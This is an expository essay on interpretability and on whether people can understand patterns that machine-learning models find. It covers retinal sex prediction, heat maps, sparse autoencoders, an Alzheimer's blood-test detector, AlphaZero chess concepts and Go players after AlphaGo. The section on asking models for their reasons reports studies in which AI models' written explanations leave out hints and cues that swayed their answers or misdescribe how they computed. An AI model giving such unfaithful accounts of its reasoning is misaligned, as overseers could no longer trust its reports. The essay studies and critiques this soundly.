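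Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. The network was right about 85.4% of the Moorfields photographs with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with a diseased one. It had evidently learned something that carries over to another camera and another set of patients, though both sets were British and some people could have been in both. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important to the network's predictions. That is plausible, but an eye with a diseased fovea often has changes elsewhere too, and any of those could have caused the errors. The network was also right about 77% of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, so it can still detect the pattern despite a good deal of blur and bad lighting.

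### Features that people can measure

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans*, photographed the eyes of 112 healthy volunteers and measured features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure, such as the angles of the vessels, how oval the optic disc is, and the colour of the retina around it. A regression that combined these measurements, with no neural network, reached an area under the curve of 77.9%, which can be compared with Poplin's 97% but not with Korot's 78.6%.

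So people could account for a fair part of the difference between the sexes by measuring shapes, distances and colours. In later work on adults over 40, the figure was 80.4%. Women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels ran closer to the fovea, and the retina around the disc was slightly greener. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, accept that their 42 measurements may not capture all of the difference.

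This group also provides the most evidence on how these features relate to sex. In both men and women, eyes with more masculine-looking retinas tend to be longer. In children, the measurements predicted sex with 56.3% accuracy at the age of eight and a half and 73.1% at eleven and a half, which would fit an effect of sex hormones, though nobody has tested this directly. Eye length can't be the whole explanation, because *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found that women's retinas are thinner even after adjustment for it. A flat photograph shows thickness poorly if at all, and a network by Munk and colleagues predicted sex better from three-dimensional scans (AUROC 0.90) than from photographs (0.80), according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*.

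### Fourteen hypotheses, five survivors

Yamashita's measurements came from clinical knowledge, so they may be unrelated to what a network uses. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in Vancouver tried to start from the network instead. They worked in four phases and used separate sets of photographs for training, a first test and a second test.

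1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC was 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another.
2. They looked at pictures of what the network responded to. Some were heat maps. Others came from software that repeatedly alters a photograph to raise the network's score for one sex. The "male" versions sprouted thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these impressions the team wrote down 14 hypotheses that a computer could measure, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men".
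3. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine showed a significant difference. (By the figures in the paper it was ten, and the table of retests omits one of them, the vessel coverage around the fovea.)
4. They retested nine on another 400 photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five survived. Men had longer vessels in total, with more branches and more junctions, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the disc.

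In the first 100 photographs, men averaged more junctions than women by 0.98 standard deviations. In the next 400, the gap was only 0.30, which means that a randomly chosen man has more junctions than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. Two of the five measurements that passed the second test only just did so, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 against a threshold of 0.05. Delavari and colleagues criticise Yamashita's first study for testing about 40 measurements on a single set of photographs without any such adjustment, and the smaller gap in their own second set shows why that matters.

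The team then tried to teach people. In each trial, 26 ophthalmologists saw a man's retina beside a woman's and had to pick the man's. At first they got 51.6% right, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 pairs with feedback, they got 65.9% right on pairs without feedback. Another 31 people, who had never worked with retinal photographs, improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the ophthalmologists' years of reading retinas gave them no advantage.

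No group practised without the presentation, so the experiment can't separate the value of the named features from that of practice. Some evidence suggests that practice alone does little. Dieck and colleagues gave 210 people an online quiz with a rule about vessel angles and 50 practice photographs with feedback, and they averaged 54% on the test. Their task was harder because they judged single photographs rather than pairs. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, still well above 54%.

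Picking the man from a random pair is exactly what AUROC measures, so people and networks can go in one table.

| Who or what judged the photographs | Training material | AUROC, or share of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin's network | 1,779,020 photographs | 0.97 |
| The network of Korot and colleagues | 173,819 photographs | 0.93 |
| The measurements of Yamashita and colleagues | 112 eyes | 0.78 |
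| The network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 photographs | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Ophthalmologists taught by the same team | a presentation and 50 pairs | 0.66 |

Delavari and colleagues note that the people they trained did about as well as their network, and take this as consistent with those people having learned everything the team extracted from it. But two judges can each be right about two pairs in three without being right about the same pairs, so we need to check whether people and network make the same mistakes. When Dieck's team compared their quiz-takers with their network, they found no significant correlation in how confidently each got photographs right.

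A larger gap in the argument is that the last two phases did not show that any network relies on the five differences they established between men's and women's retinas. Nobody thinned the vessels in a photograph to see whether the score changed. A network that reaches 0.97 must also be using a good deal that nobody has yet described.

### How a heat map works, and when it fails

*A panoramic perspective*, a 2026 review of AI for diabetic eye disease, reports that Grad-CAM and related methods are still the most widely used way to explain a network's classification of a retinal photograph. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of the network that still has a spatial layout, which consists of many small grids called channels. Each channel responds more strongly in some parts of the image than in others. Software calculates how much the score for the chosen classification would rise if a channel's response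 rose slightly, and uses this as the channel's weight. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results, sets negative values to zero and stretches the resulting grid over the photograph.

Suppose there are only two channels. One responds at the optic disc with a strength of 3, and each unit of its response raises the score for "male" by 0.5. The other responds at the macula, the area around the fovea, with a strength of 2, and each unit lowers the score for "male" by 0.2. The map for "male" has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at the disc. At the macula it gets −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, which becomes zero, so the map highlights only the disc. If each channel has an equal and opposite effect on the score for "female", the map for "female" has 0.4 at the macula and zero at the disc, even though the network responded to the same two places both times.

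In the Vancouver group's next study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to predict sex, using 2,967 photographs of eyes that diabetes had damaged. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The networks had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes the maps for the two sexes had looked alike. The team suggests that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels.

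Heat maps are limited evidence for that conclusion. As the two-channel example shows, maps for opposite verdicts can differ even if the network uses the same places in every eye. The contrast with healthy eyes does suggest that something changed, but the healthy photographs came from other sources. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that the maps show regions but can't identify the lesions or other features in them, and that they did not test the networks on outside data. They have finished the second phase described in their 2023 study but have not begun the third.

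Worse, some heat maps barely depend on what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its classifications should change drastically. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and compared its maps with those from a properly trained network. Plain Grad-CAM did reasonably well. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer one to add detail, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Much of that detail comes from edges in the image, which a simple edge detector would also pick out without any training.

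Both Vancouver studies used Guided Grad-CAM to make their heat maps. The optic disc and the vessels have some of the strongest edges in a retinal photograph, so the maps might have highlighted them regardless of what the network had learned. In 2023 the team trained a second network on shuffled labels as a benchmark for accuracy. Heat maps from that network would have been a direct check on whether the highlighting depended on what the first network had learned.

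This need not undermine the 2023 study, which used the maps only as inspiration. A hypothesis that holds up on 400 new photographs is just as sound if it came from a poor map. But a poor map steers people towards features that are already conspicuous. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, find a similar bias in another approach, in which a network learns what healthy retinas look like and flags departures from it. Such networks mostly rediscover known signs with strong contrast and clear boundaries, while subtler signs remain hard to capture.

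Dieck's team used a cruder method that avoids the problem. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how much the network's score changed when the square covered each spot, so the result depends directly on the network's behaviour. Across 120 photographs, covering the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of cases, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. Like every heat map, though, this shows where to look but not what is different there, and the team found nothing when they looked at the macula.

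### Morphing an image until people can name the change

Researchers can find out what a network responds to by having software redraw an image so that the network's score goes up, then asking people what has changed. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues did this at Google in four steps in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023).

1. They trained a classifier, and went on only if it did well on held-out images.
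2. They trained a second network to redraw the images. Its training penalised it if a redrawn image looked different from the original or if the classifier's response to it changed, so it had to learn to draw whatever the classifier relied on.
3. The second network has thousands of internal settings, each of which alters the picture in its own way. Software turned them up and down one at a time and kept those that moved the classifier's score the most.
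4. A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers watched each change as an animation, said what they saw and suggested why it might go with the label.

The method recovered signs that doctors already knew, such as the pale spokes of a cataract, which is reassuring. It also revealed shortcuts that classifiers were using. One classifier predicted low levels of haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, from photographs of the outside of the eye, and thicker eyeliner raised its score. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner.

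In the morphs for sex, the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, became more visible as the retina became more "male". Earlier research had suggested the reverse. The panel suspected a peculiarity of the data, such as differences in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation between the men and women in UK Biobank. None of Delavari's five surviving findings involves the choroid, so two careful attempts to identify what networks use for the same task produced different answers. Both could be right, because a network can use many weak signs at once.

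Economists have taken the method furthest. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied judges in North Carolina who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A network given only a defendant's mugshot could account for up to half of the variation in the judges' decisions that their models could predict. To find out what the network was using, they generated artificial faces and morphed each one towards a higher or lower predicted chance of jail. When they showed people the resulting pairs and asked what differed, people said one face looked better groomed.

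Ludwig and Mullainathan then had other people rate real mugshots for grooming, and found that judges did jail well-groomed defendants less often. Next they looked for morphs that changed the prediction without changing grooming. People who compared these named a second feature, a heavier or fuller face, and defendants with such faces were also released more often. Race and other demographic facts did not explain either result.

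Returning to real photographs makes this method convincing. A morph may carry invisible changes along with the visible one, and Ilyas and his co-authors have shown that networks can respond strongly to features people cannot perceive. People would then name the eyeliner or the haircut even though something else had changed the score. If the named feature also predicts the outcome in unaltered photographs, the association is at least real, though the feature may still not be a cause. For example, a well-groomed defendant may have had a relative who brought him a razor, and the judge may have been reacting to the relative.

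Morphing can make a faint pattern large enough to see, but people may still be unable to say what it is. Lang and colleagues report changes that were plainly visible in the animations but that the experts could neither describe nor explain. The method also needs a great many images with a standard layout.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Heat maps and morphs work from the image, while two other methods work from the numbers inside the network. Because a network's representations are usually distributed, any one of those numbers may not stand for anything by itself. Suppose a network represents a DNA fragment with three numbers. Each unit of "short" adds 1, 2 and 1 to them, and each unit of "chemically marked" adds 2, 1 and 1. The network then represents a fragment with two units of "short" and one of "marked" as 4, 5, 3, none of which measures shortness.

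A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the internal numbers to predict something they already know about each example. Here the right probe for shortness is the second number minus the third, 5 − 3 = 2. If a probe works on new examples, the internal numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might recover the brand of scanner from a cancer detector's internal numbers even though the detector's verdicts don't depend on the brand. Researchers can also only probe for properties they have thought of.

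A sparse autoencoder works without such a list. It is a small network that converts the internal numbers x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds x by multiplying one fixed pattern per feature by that feature's strength and adding the results. Training adjusts the patterns to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to x, while allowing only a few features to be active at once. In the example, the autoencoder would ideally find the patterns (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) and give their strengths as 2 and 1. Its output would not include what the patterns mean, so people have to label each feature by looking at which fragments activate it.

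Researchers find out which features drive a result by multiplying each feature's strength by how much the final score would change per unit of that feature. If the disease score rises by 0.3 for each unit of the "short" feature, that feature adds 0.6 to the score of a fragment with two units.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, with different random starting weights, and reported in 2025 that in one large case only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues found the same year that autoencoders produce features that look similarly interpretable whether the language model has been trained or has random weights. Like a clear heat map, a feature that is easy to label is therefore weak evidence of what a model learned, and researchers have to test the feature by other means.

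### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which describes how its researchers tried to find out what a medical detector was using. The detector, Pleiades, is a model with 7 billion weights that belongs to another company, Prima Mente. It learned from DNA sequences, including the chemical marks called methylation that help switch genes on and off. Dying cells shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from those fragments in samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

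The researchers expected the detector to rely on methylation, which earlier work had tied to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that Pleiades accurately represented both the methylation and the length of a fragment. But the nine sparse autoencoder features that accounted for most of the detector's performance all correlated strongly with fragment length. Length is a reasonable thing for a biological model to track, because DNA in cells winds around protein spools and enzymes tend to cut between them. A fragment of about 167 base pairs is the DNA from one spool plus a short connecting piece.

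The researchers next built a model that anyone can read. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 measures in all, and repeatedly resampled the training patients to see which measures kept predicting the disease. Eleven did so in at least 90% of the resamples. The researchers fitted a logistic regression using those eleven and tested it on 25 people from a different group of patients.

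| What the simple model used | AUROC on 25 outside patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Length did best of the three, but with 25 patients the intervals overlap so much that its lead could be luck. The low end of its interval is close to chance. The combined model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it does not detect nervous system damage in general.

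Goodfire acknowledges that its methods can show what drives the model's predictions, but not whether that is the biology of the disease or an artefact of how people collected the data. An artefact is plausible here because white cells burst and release long pieces of DNA if a tube of blood stands too long before processing. If a clinic handled patients' tubes differently from those of healthy volunteers, fragment length would predict the diagnosis very well. The researchers ranked the measures within each person to reduce such effects. The outside group offers some further protection, though it also came from an Oxford project.

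Goodfire has found a good candidate for the pattern but has no evidence yet about the link. This is still progress over a score alone, because nobody could have designed an experiment to check what Pleiades responds to without a specific candidate. Now a laboratory can leave tubes of blood standing for different lengths of time and measure the fragments. Goodfire describes the work as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first, which seems right.

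### Asking the model for its reasons

A doctor can ask a general-purpose model that takes both images and text why it gave its verdict, which seems simpler than using these other methods. The answer is usually fluent and sensible, but it may not describe what produced the verdict. Researchers can test this by deliberately introducing something that influences the verdict and checking whether the model mentions it.

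Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with text in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

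Models' explanations seem to be even less reliable when images are involved. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025), Sriram Balasubramanian, Samyadeep Basu and Soheil Feizi ran a similar test on vision-language models, putting misleading cues in both text and images. The models seldom mentioned the subtle visual cues that had influenced them, and mentioned explicit textual ones more often. This was true even of models trained to reason at length. A detector's shortcut, such as a scanner's texture, is a subtle visual cue, so a stated explanation would probably leave it out.

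Researchers have also compared a model's explanation of its reasoning with its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used tools related to sparse autoencoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training, so its explanation need not match its method.

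These models are old, and newer ones may report their cues more often. But the mirage study of March 2026 included some of the strongest models of that time, and they described findings in scans that did not exist, so those descriptions can't have come from an image.

Patterns that people can't see are probably the hardest case. A model learns to explain verdicts from what people have written, and until 2020 hardly anyone had written about how to tell a man's retina from a woman's. If a model now answers that the vessels look more prominent, it may be repeating Delavari's paper. A doctor could test the answer by fading the vessels in the photograph, asking for the verdict again several times, and checking whether it changes more often than when she fades something else.

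## When a machine-found pattern becomes human understanding

If fading the vessels changed the model's answer, the doctor would know that the model relies on them, but she would still not understand why men's vessels differ from women's.

Scientists often detect a pattern some time before they can explain it. In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year PhD student, was monitoring a new radio telescope and noticed bursts from one patch of sky that recurred at a fixed interval. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, describe how she thought of it as "scruff", kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. Nobody yet knew what was sending the pulses. Astronomers soon explained them as beams from a spinning neutron star, the very dense remnant of a dead star. A star that gives off energy this way should spin more and more slowly,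 so astronomers could also predict that its pulses would come further apart, which they do.

A person can hear the right explanation and still not understand it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't know how wiring can start a fire, so he couldn't say whether the house would have survived with the electricity switched off. A doctor who has only read that REDMOD's textures come from disturbed tissue is in a similar position, even if the hypothesis is true.

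### Sullivan's argument about the link

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) asks whether scientists who choose opaque models are giving up understanding for accuracy. One of her examples is a model that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions more accurately than its competitors but is more opaque. She thinks opacity is mostly not to blame for a lack of understanding.

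The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation helps to show why. Two groups of people live on a grid, and each person moves if too few neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce a sharply divided grid. Someone who runs this model on a computer can learn from it without knowing how the program stores the grid or in what order it updates the squares. But unless she also has evidence that real families move for such reasons, she learns only how segregation could arise. Sullivan calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that this is also what limits understanding from trained networks. In a later reply to critics, Sullivan notes that such networks start from data rather than a theory or hypothesis. A modeller who starts from a theory usually has some reason for each part of the model, while a network's developers may have none.

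The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that if understanding something means being able to explain it, people's poor grasp of deep networks does limit what they can understand with them. This objection seems strong when we compare a deep network with Schelling's model. Only the computer code is hidden in Schelling's model, and anyone can follow how individual moves add up to a divided grid, but with a deep network the explanation would have to come from the hidden part.

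### A detector with a known link and one without

In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford reported that a network could recognise skin cancer in photographs about as well as dermatologists. The link between a mole's appearance and melanoma is well studied. Dermatologists look for moles with uneven colour, ragged borders and an asymmetrical shape, and they know that cancerous cells grow and spread irregularly. If the network responds to these signs, there is little doubt about why they are associated with cancer.

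But the network might respond to something else. Members of the Stanford group later noticed that one of their algorithms seemed more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, probably because dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them. What doctors know about melanoma doesn't support a diagnosis based on a ruler. People therefore have to know which pattern a detector uses before they can tell whether their evidence for a link applies to it. Sullivan seems to accept this, since she has also written that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works.

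Even if the network uses the signs in the textbook, the doctor's understanding comes from the textbook. A dermatologist who had never heard of the network would understand melanoma just as well. Räz and Beisbart's objection is convincing here, because the network identifies melanomas but explains nothing about them.

The networks that tell men's retinas from women's are a better case for Sullivan. Researchers have established several differences between the retinas, but none has a settled explanation. Suppose someone published a readable account of what every weight in such a network does. Ophthalmologists would learn which features it uses, but not why men have more vessel junctions. To find that out, they would have to study people, for instance by photographing patients' retinas before and after hormone treatment. If the vessels changed, hormones would be part of the explanation.

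So people need both the pattern and the link, and Sullivan is right that they can have both without tracing a network's calculations. An opaque network can start the process by revealing a difference that nobody had thought to explain, as with the retinas.

### A rule that people can read

People understand a pattern much more easily when the machine returns something they can read. Duede and Friedman describe an example from bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before anyone knows the size of the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best-fit, puts each item in the bin where it will leave the least space.

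Researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model write new rules as short programs. Other software tested each rule and returned the best ones to the model to improve, for about a million rounds. The winning rule scores every bin but penalizes the one that best-fit would choose. The penalty is the fourth power of the space that would be left in that bin, so it is 1 if one unit would remain and 625 if five would. The rule therefore uses that bin when the fit is nearly perfect and otherwise tends to put the item in a roomier one.

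Someone who reads this can see why it works. A gap of five units may stay empty for good, while a larger gap will probably hold a later item. She can also work out that the rule should stop helping if many tiny items are on the way, because small gaps then do no harm. She understands the rule without knowing how the language model produced it, as Sullivan's argument would lead us to expect.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

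Most trained networks don't return a readable rule, so people have to extract what the network has learned. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to do this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Chess is a favourable case because the rules settle how a move leads to a win, so a player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can test it by playing out the continuations.

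AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. The researchers extracted concepts from both in three steps.

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, differing slightly in strength, disagreed about the best move. They hoped in this way to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several inferior ones from its search, and recorded the network's internal numbers after each move.
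3. They looked for a list of weights, v, that gives a higher total along the preferred line than along the inferior ones. If z⁺ stands for the internal numbers on the preferred line and z⁻ for those on an inferior one, the condition is v·z⁺ > v·z⁻ at each move. Of all the lists that meet it, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

For example, suppose the internal numbers are 5, 2 and 1 on the preferred line and 3, 2 and 4 on an inferior one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 meet the condition using only the first number, giving totals of 5 and 3. The team also searched for weights that represent something a good plan avoids. Each list of weights is a candidate concept. Other positions where the same weights separate good plans from inferior ones are examples of that concept, which the team could use as puzzles.

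Many candidate concepts applied to only one position or repeated what people already know. To find out which were teachable, the team used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles, then trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and 50 passes through the puzzles improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of its usual training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

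The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. The team ran positions from both through the network and summarised the network's internal numbers for each set as a collection of basic patterns. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately with the patterns from AlphaZero's games than with those from grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

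"Novel" is a little strong for what this filter measures. An idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get the chance to play could pass it. Schut and colleagues accept that parts of the concepts are familiar but say the combinations are new.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six, and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing without that pawn move.

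### What the grandmasters' scores show

The team worked with four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of ranked players. Each first tried 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

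| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. If studying the solutions had no effect and each player was as likely to get better as worse, all four would improve about one time in 16.

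The 13 concepts give a more sensitive test. Players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but 0.12 looks too small. The ordinary standard error for these results has to be at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

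What the players learned is also uncertain. After a dozen puzzles where the natural move was wrong, a player may start to distrust natural moves, which would help on the new puzzles even if she had learned no particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unobvious moves all the time. They had a suitable control for their student networks, some of which trained on random positions, but none for the grandmasters. Because each player studied different concepts, the team could have tested each one on some of another player's puzzles at the end. Equal improvement on those would have suggested a general change of attitude.

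The players seem to have understood individual plans. One explained that a queen move stopped an enemy knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared an advance elsewhere. It is much less clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. If the players learned the concepts, they learned them more as a skill than as something they could explain to a student.

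### Whether networks think in human concepts

Teaching people a network's concepts should be easier if those concepts resemble ones they already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a gloomier conclusion about a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They fitted probes to its internal numbers to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, the best probes reached accuracies of up to about 85%. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually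 fallen to between 50 and 65%, and guessing would achieve about 50%.

They also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places, which makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take the drop as a sign that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues go too far when they say that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. They compared layers of a single network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The early layers are close to the raw board, and a probe can read many concepts fairly directly from the board itself. The late layers have to produce a move and can drop information that no longer affects that choice. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe did worst, although it received the most information.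 This suggests that there were too few labelled positions to train it, so a low score doesn't show that a concept is missing.

Schut and colleagues took AlphaZero's concepts from layers near the end of its network, and the grandmasters improved after being taught them. This is some evidence against the view that people cannot understand late layers, though the two networks are built differently.

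### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to players the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to score each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. If the best move would win 60% of the time and the player's move 57%, the player's move loses 3 points and scores 97 out of 100.

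The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, and then rose sharply. Players also left known sequences earlier in their games. Shin and colleagues define a novel move as the first move that makes a game different from every earlier one. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so novel moves were only 0.09 points worse.

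Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet play improved up to about move 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line, when a memorised sequence would be no help. Those replies had improved too.

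These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but copying probably explains part of the gain. A player who copied KataGo's second choice, or another program's first choice, would pass the first test. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the programs' moves much more often since 2017.

Other things also changed in Go after 2016, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps show whether the programs contributed. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

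Go players improved even in positions nobody had seen before, which suggests that they learned something general. Their better scores alone don't show understanding, since they may only have developed better instincts about where to put the next stone. They had an advantage over radiologists because they could try any move against the program, see its reply within seconds, and repeat this thousands of times.

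### Patterns too complex to teach

Go players have still learned only a small part of what the programs can do. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of this gap comes from sheer calculation, and when a program wins because it examined thousands more continuations, the win contains no new idea for people to learn.

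Even when a machine-found pattern can be taught, people may have to settle for a simplified version, which can still be understanding. Physicists explain how a gas behaves by treating its molecules as points that don't attract one another. Real molecules have size and do attract one another, but the explanation works because this makes little difference at ordinary pressures, and physicists know roughly when it starts to matter. Counting a chess queen as nine points is a similar simplification. A player understands more if she also knows that the count can mislead her when the enemy king is exposed.

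A simplified version is much less satisfactory if it leaves out most of what matters. The ophthalmologists who learned a few differences between men's and women's retinas achieved only about a third of the best network's advantage over guessing. They had learned something true about retinas, but they did not understand how the network does so well.

Sometimes a pattern has too many parts to learn, but the general explanation is simple. Geneticists have linked human height to about 12,000 places in the genome, most with a tiny effect. People can't keep them all in mind, but they can understand that many small inherited differences add up, and why two tall parents sometimes have a short child. The textures REDMOD uses might also be too numerous to learn but simple to explain in general terms.

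A pattern can also be very hard to find but easy to understand. Imagine ten features of a scan, each equally likely to be present or absent, and a disease that occurs exactly when an odd number of them are present. Someone who looked at any nine of the features would learn nothing about the disease, yet the whole rule fits in one sentence. People can therefore sometimes understand a pattern once it has been found, even if they couldn't see any trace of it before.

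Language can be another obstacle. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) points out that to translate a model's output into scientific concepts, researchers may need theoretical assumptions about the subject they hoped the model would help them understand. For instance, if software sorts cells into groups, biologists will probably name the groups after the cell types they know, so a new type could end up with an old name. Schut and colleagues met the same problem with AlphaZero, because any description of a new idea in existing words makes it sound like an old one. They avoided it by teaching with examples, which works if the learner can check her attempts against a reliable answer, as a chess player can.

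### Progress without anyone understanding

Perhaps science doesn't need people to understand what machines find. Duede and Friedman argue that AI systems can make scientific discoveries without competence in the field, awareness of their own limits or general knowledge of the subject. They say that Bell Burnell also lacked much of this when she noticed the pulses, and that it would be absurd to deny that she discovered something. On their account, a discovery either reveals a gap in what people know or fills one. The bin-packing rule filled a gap, because mathematicians expected better rules to exist but didn't know what they were.

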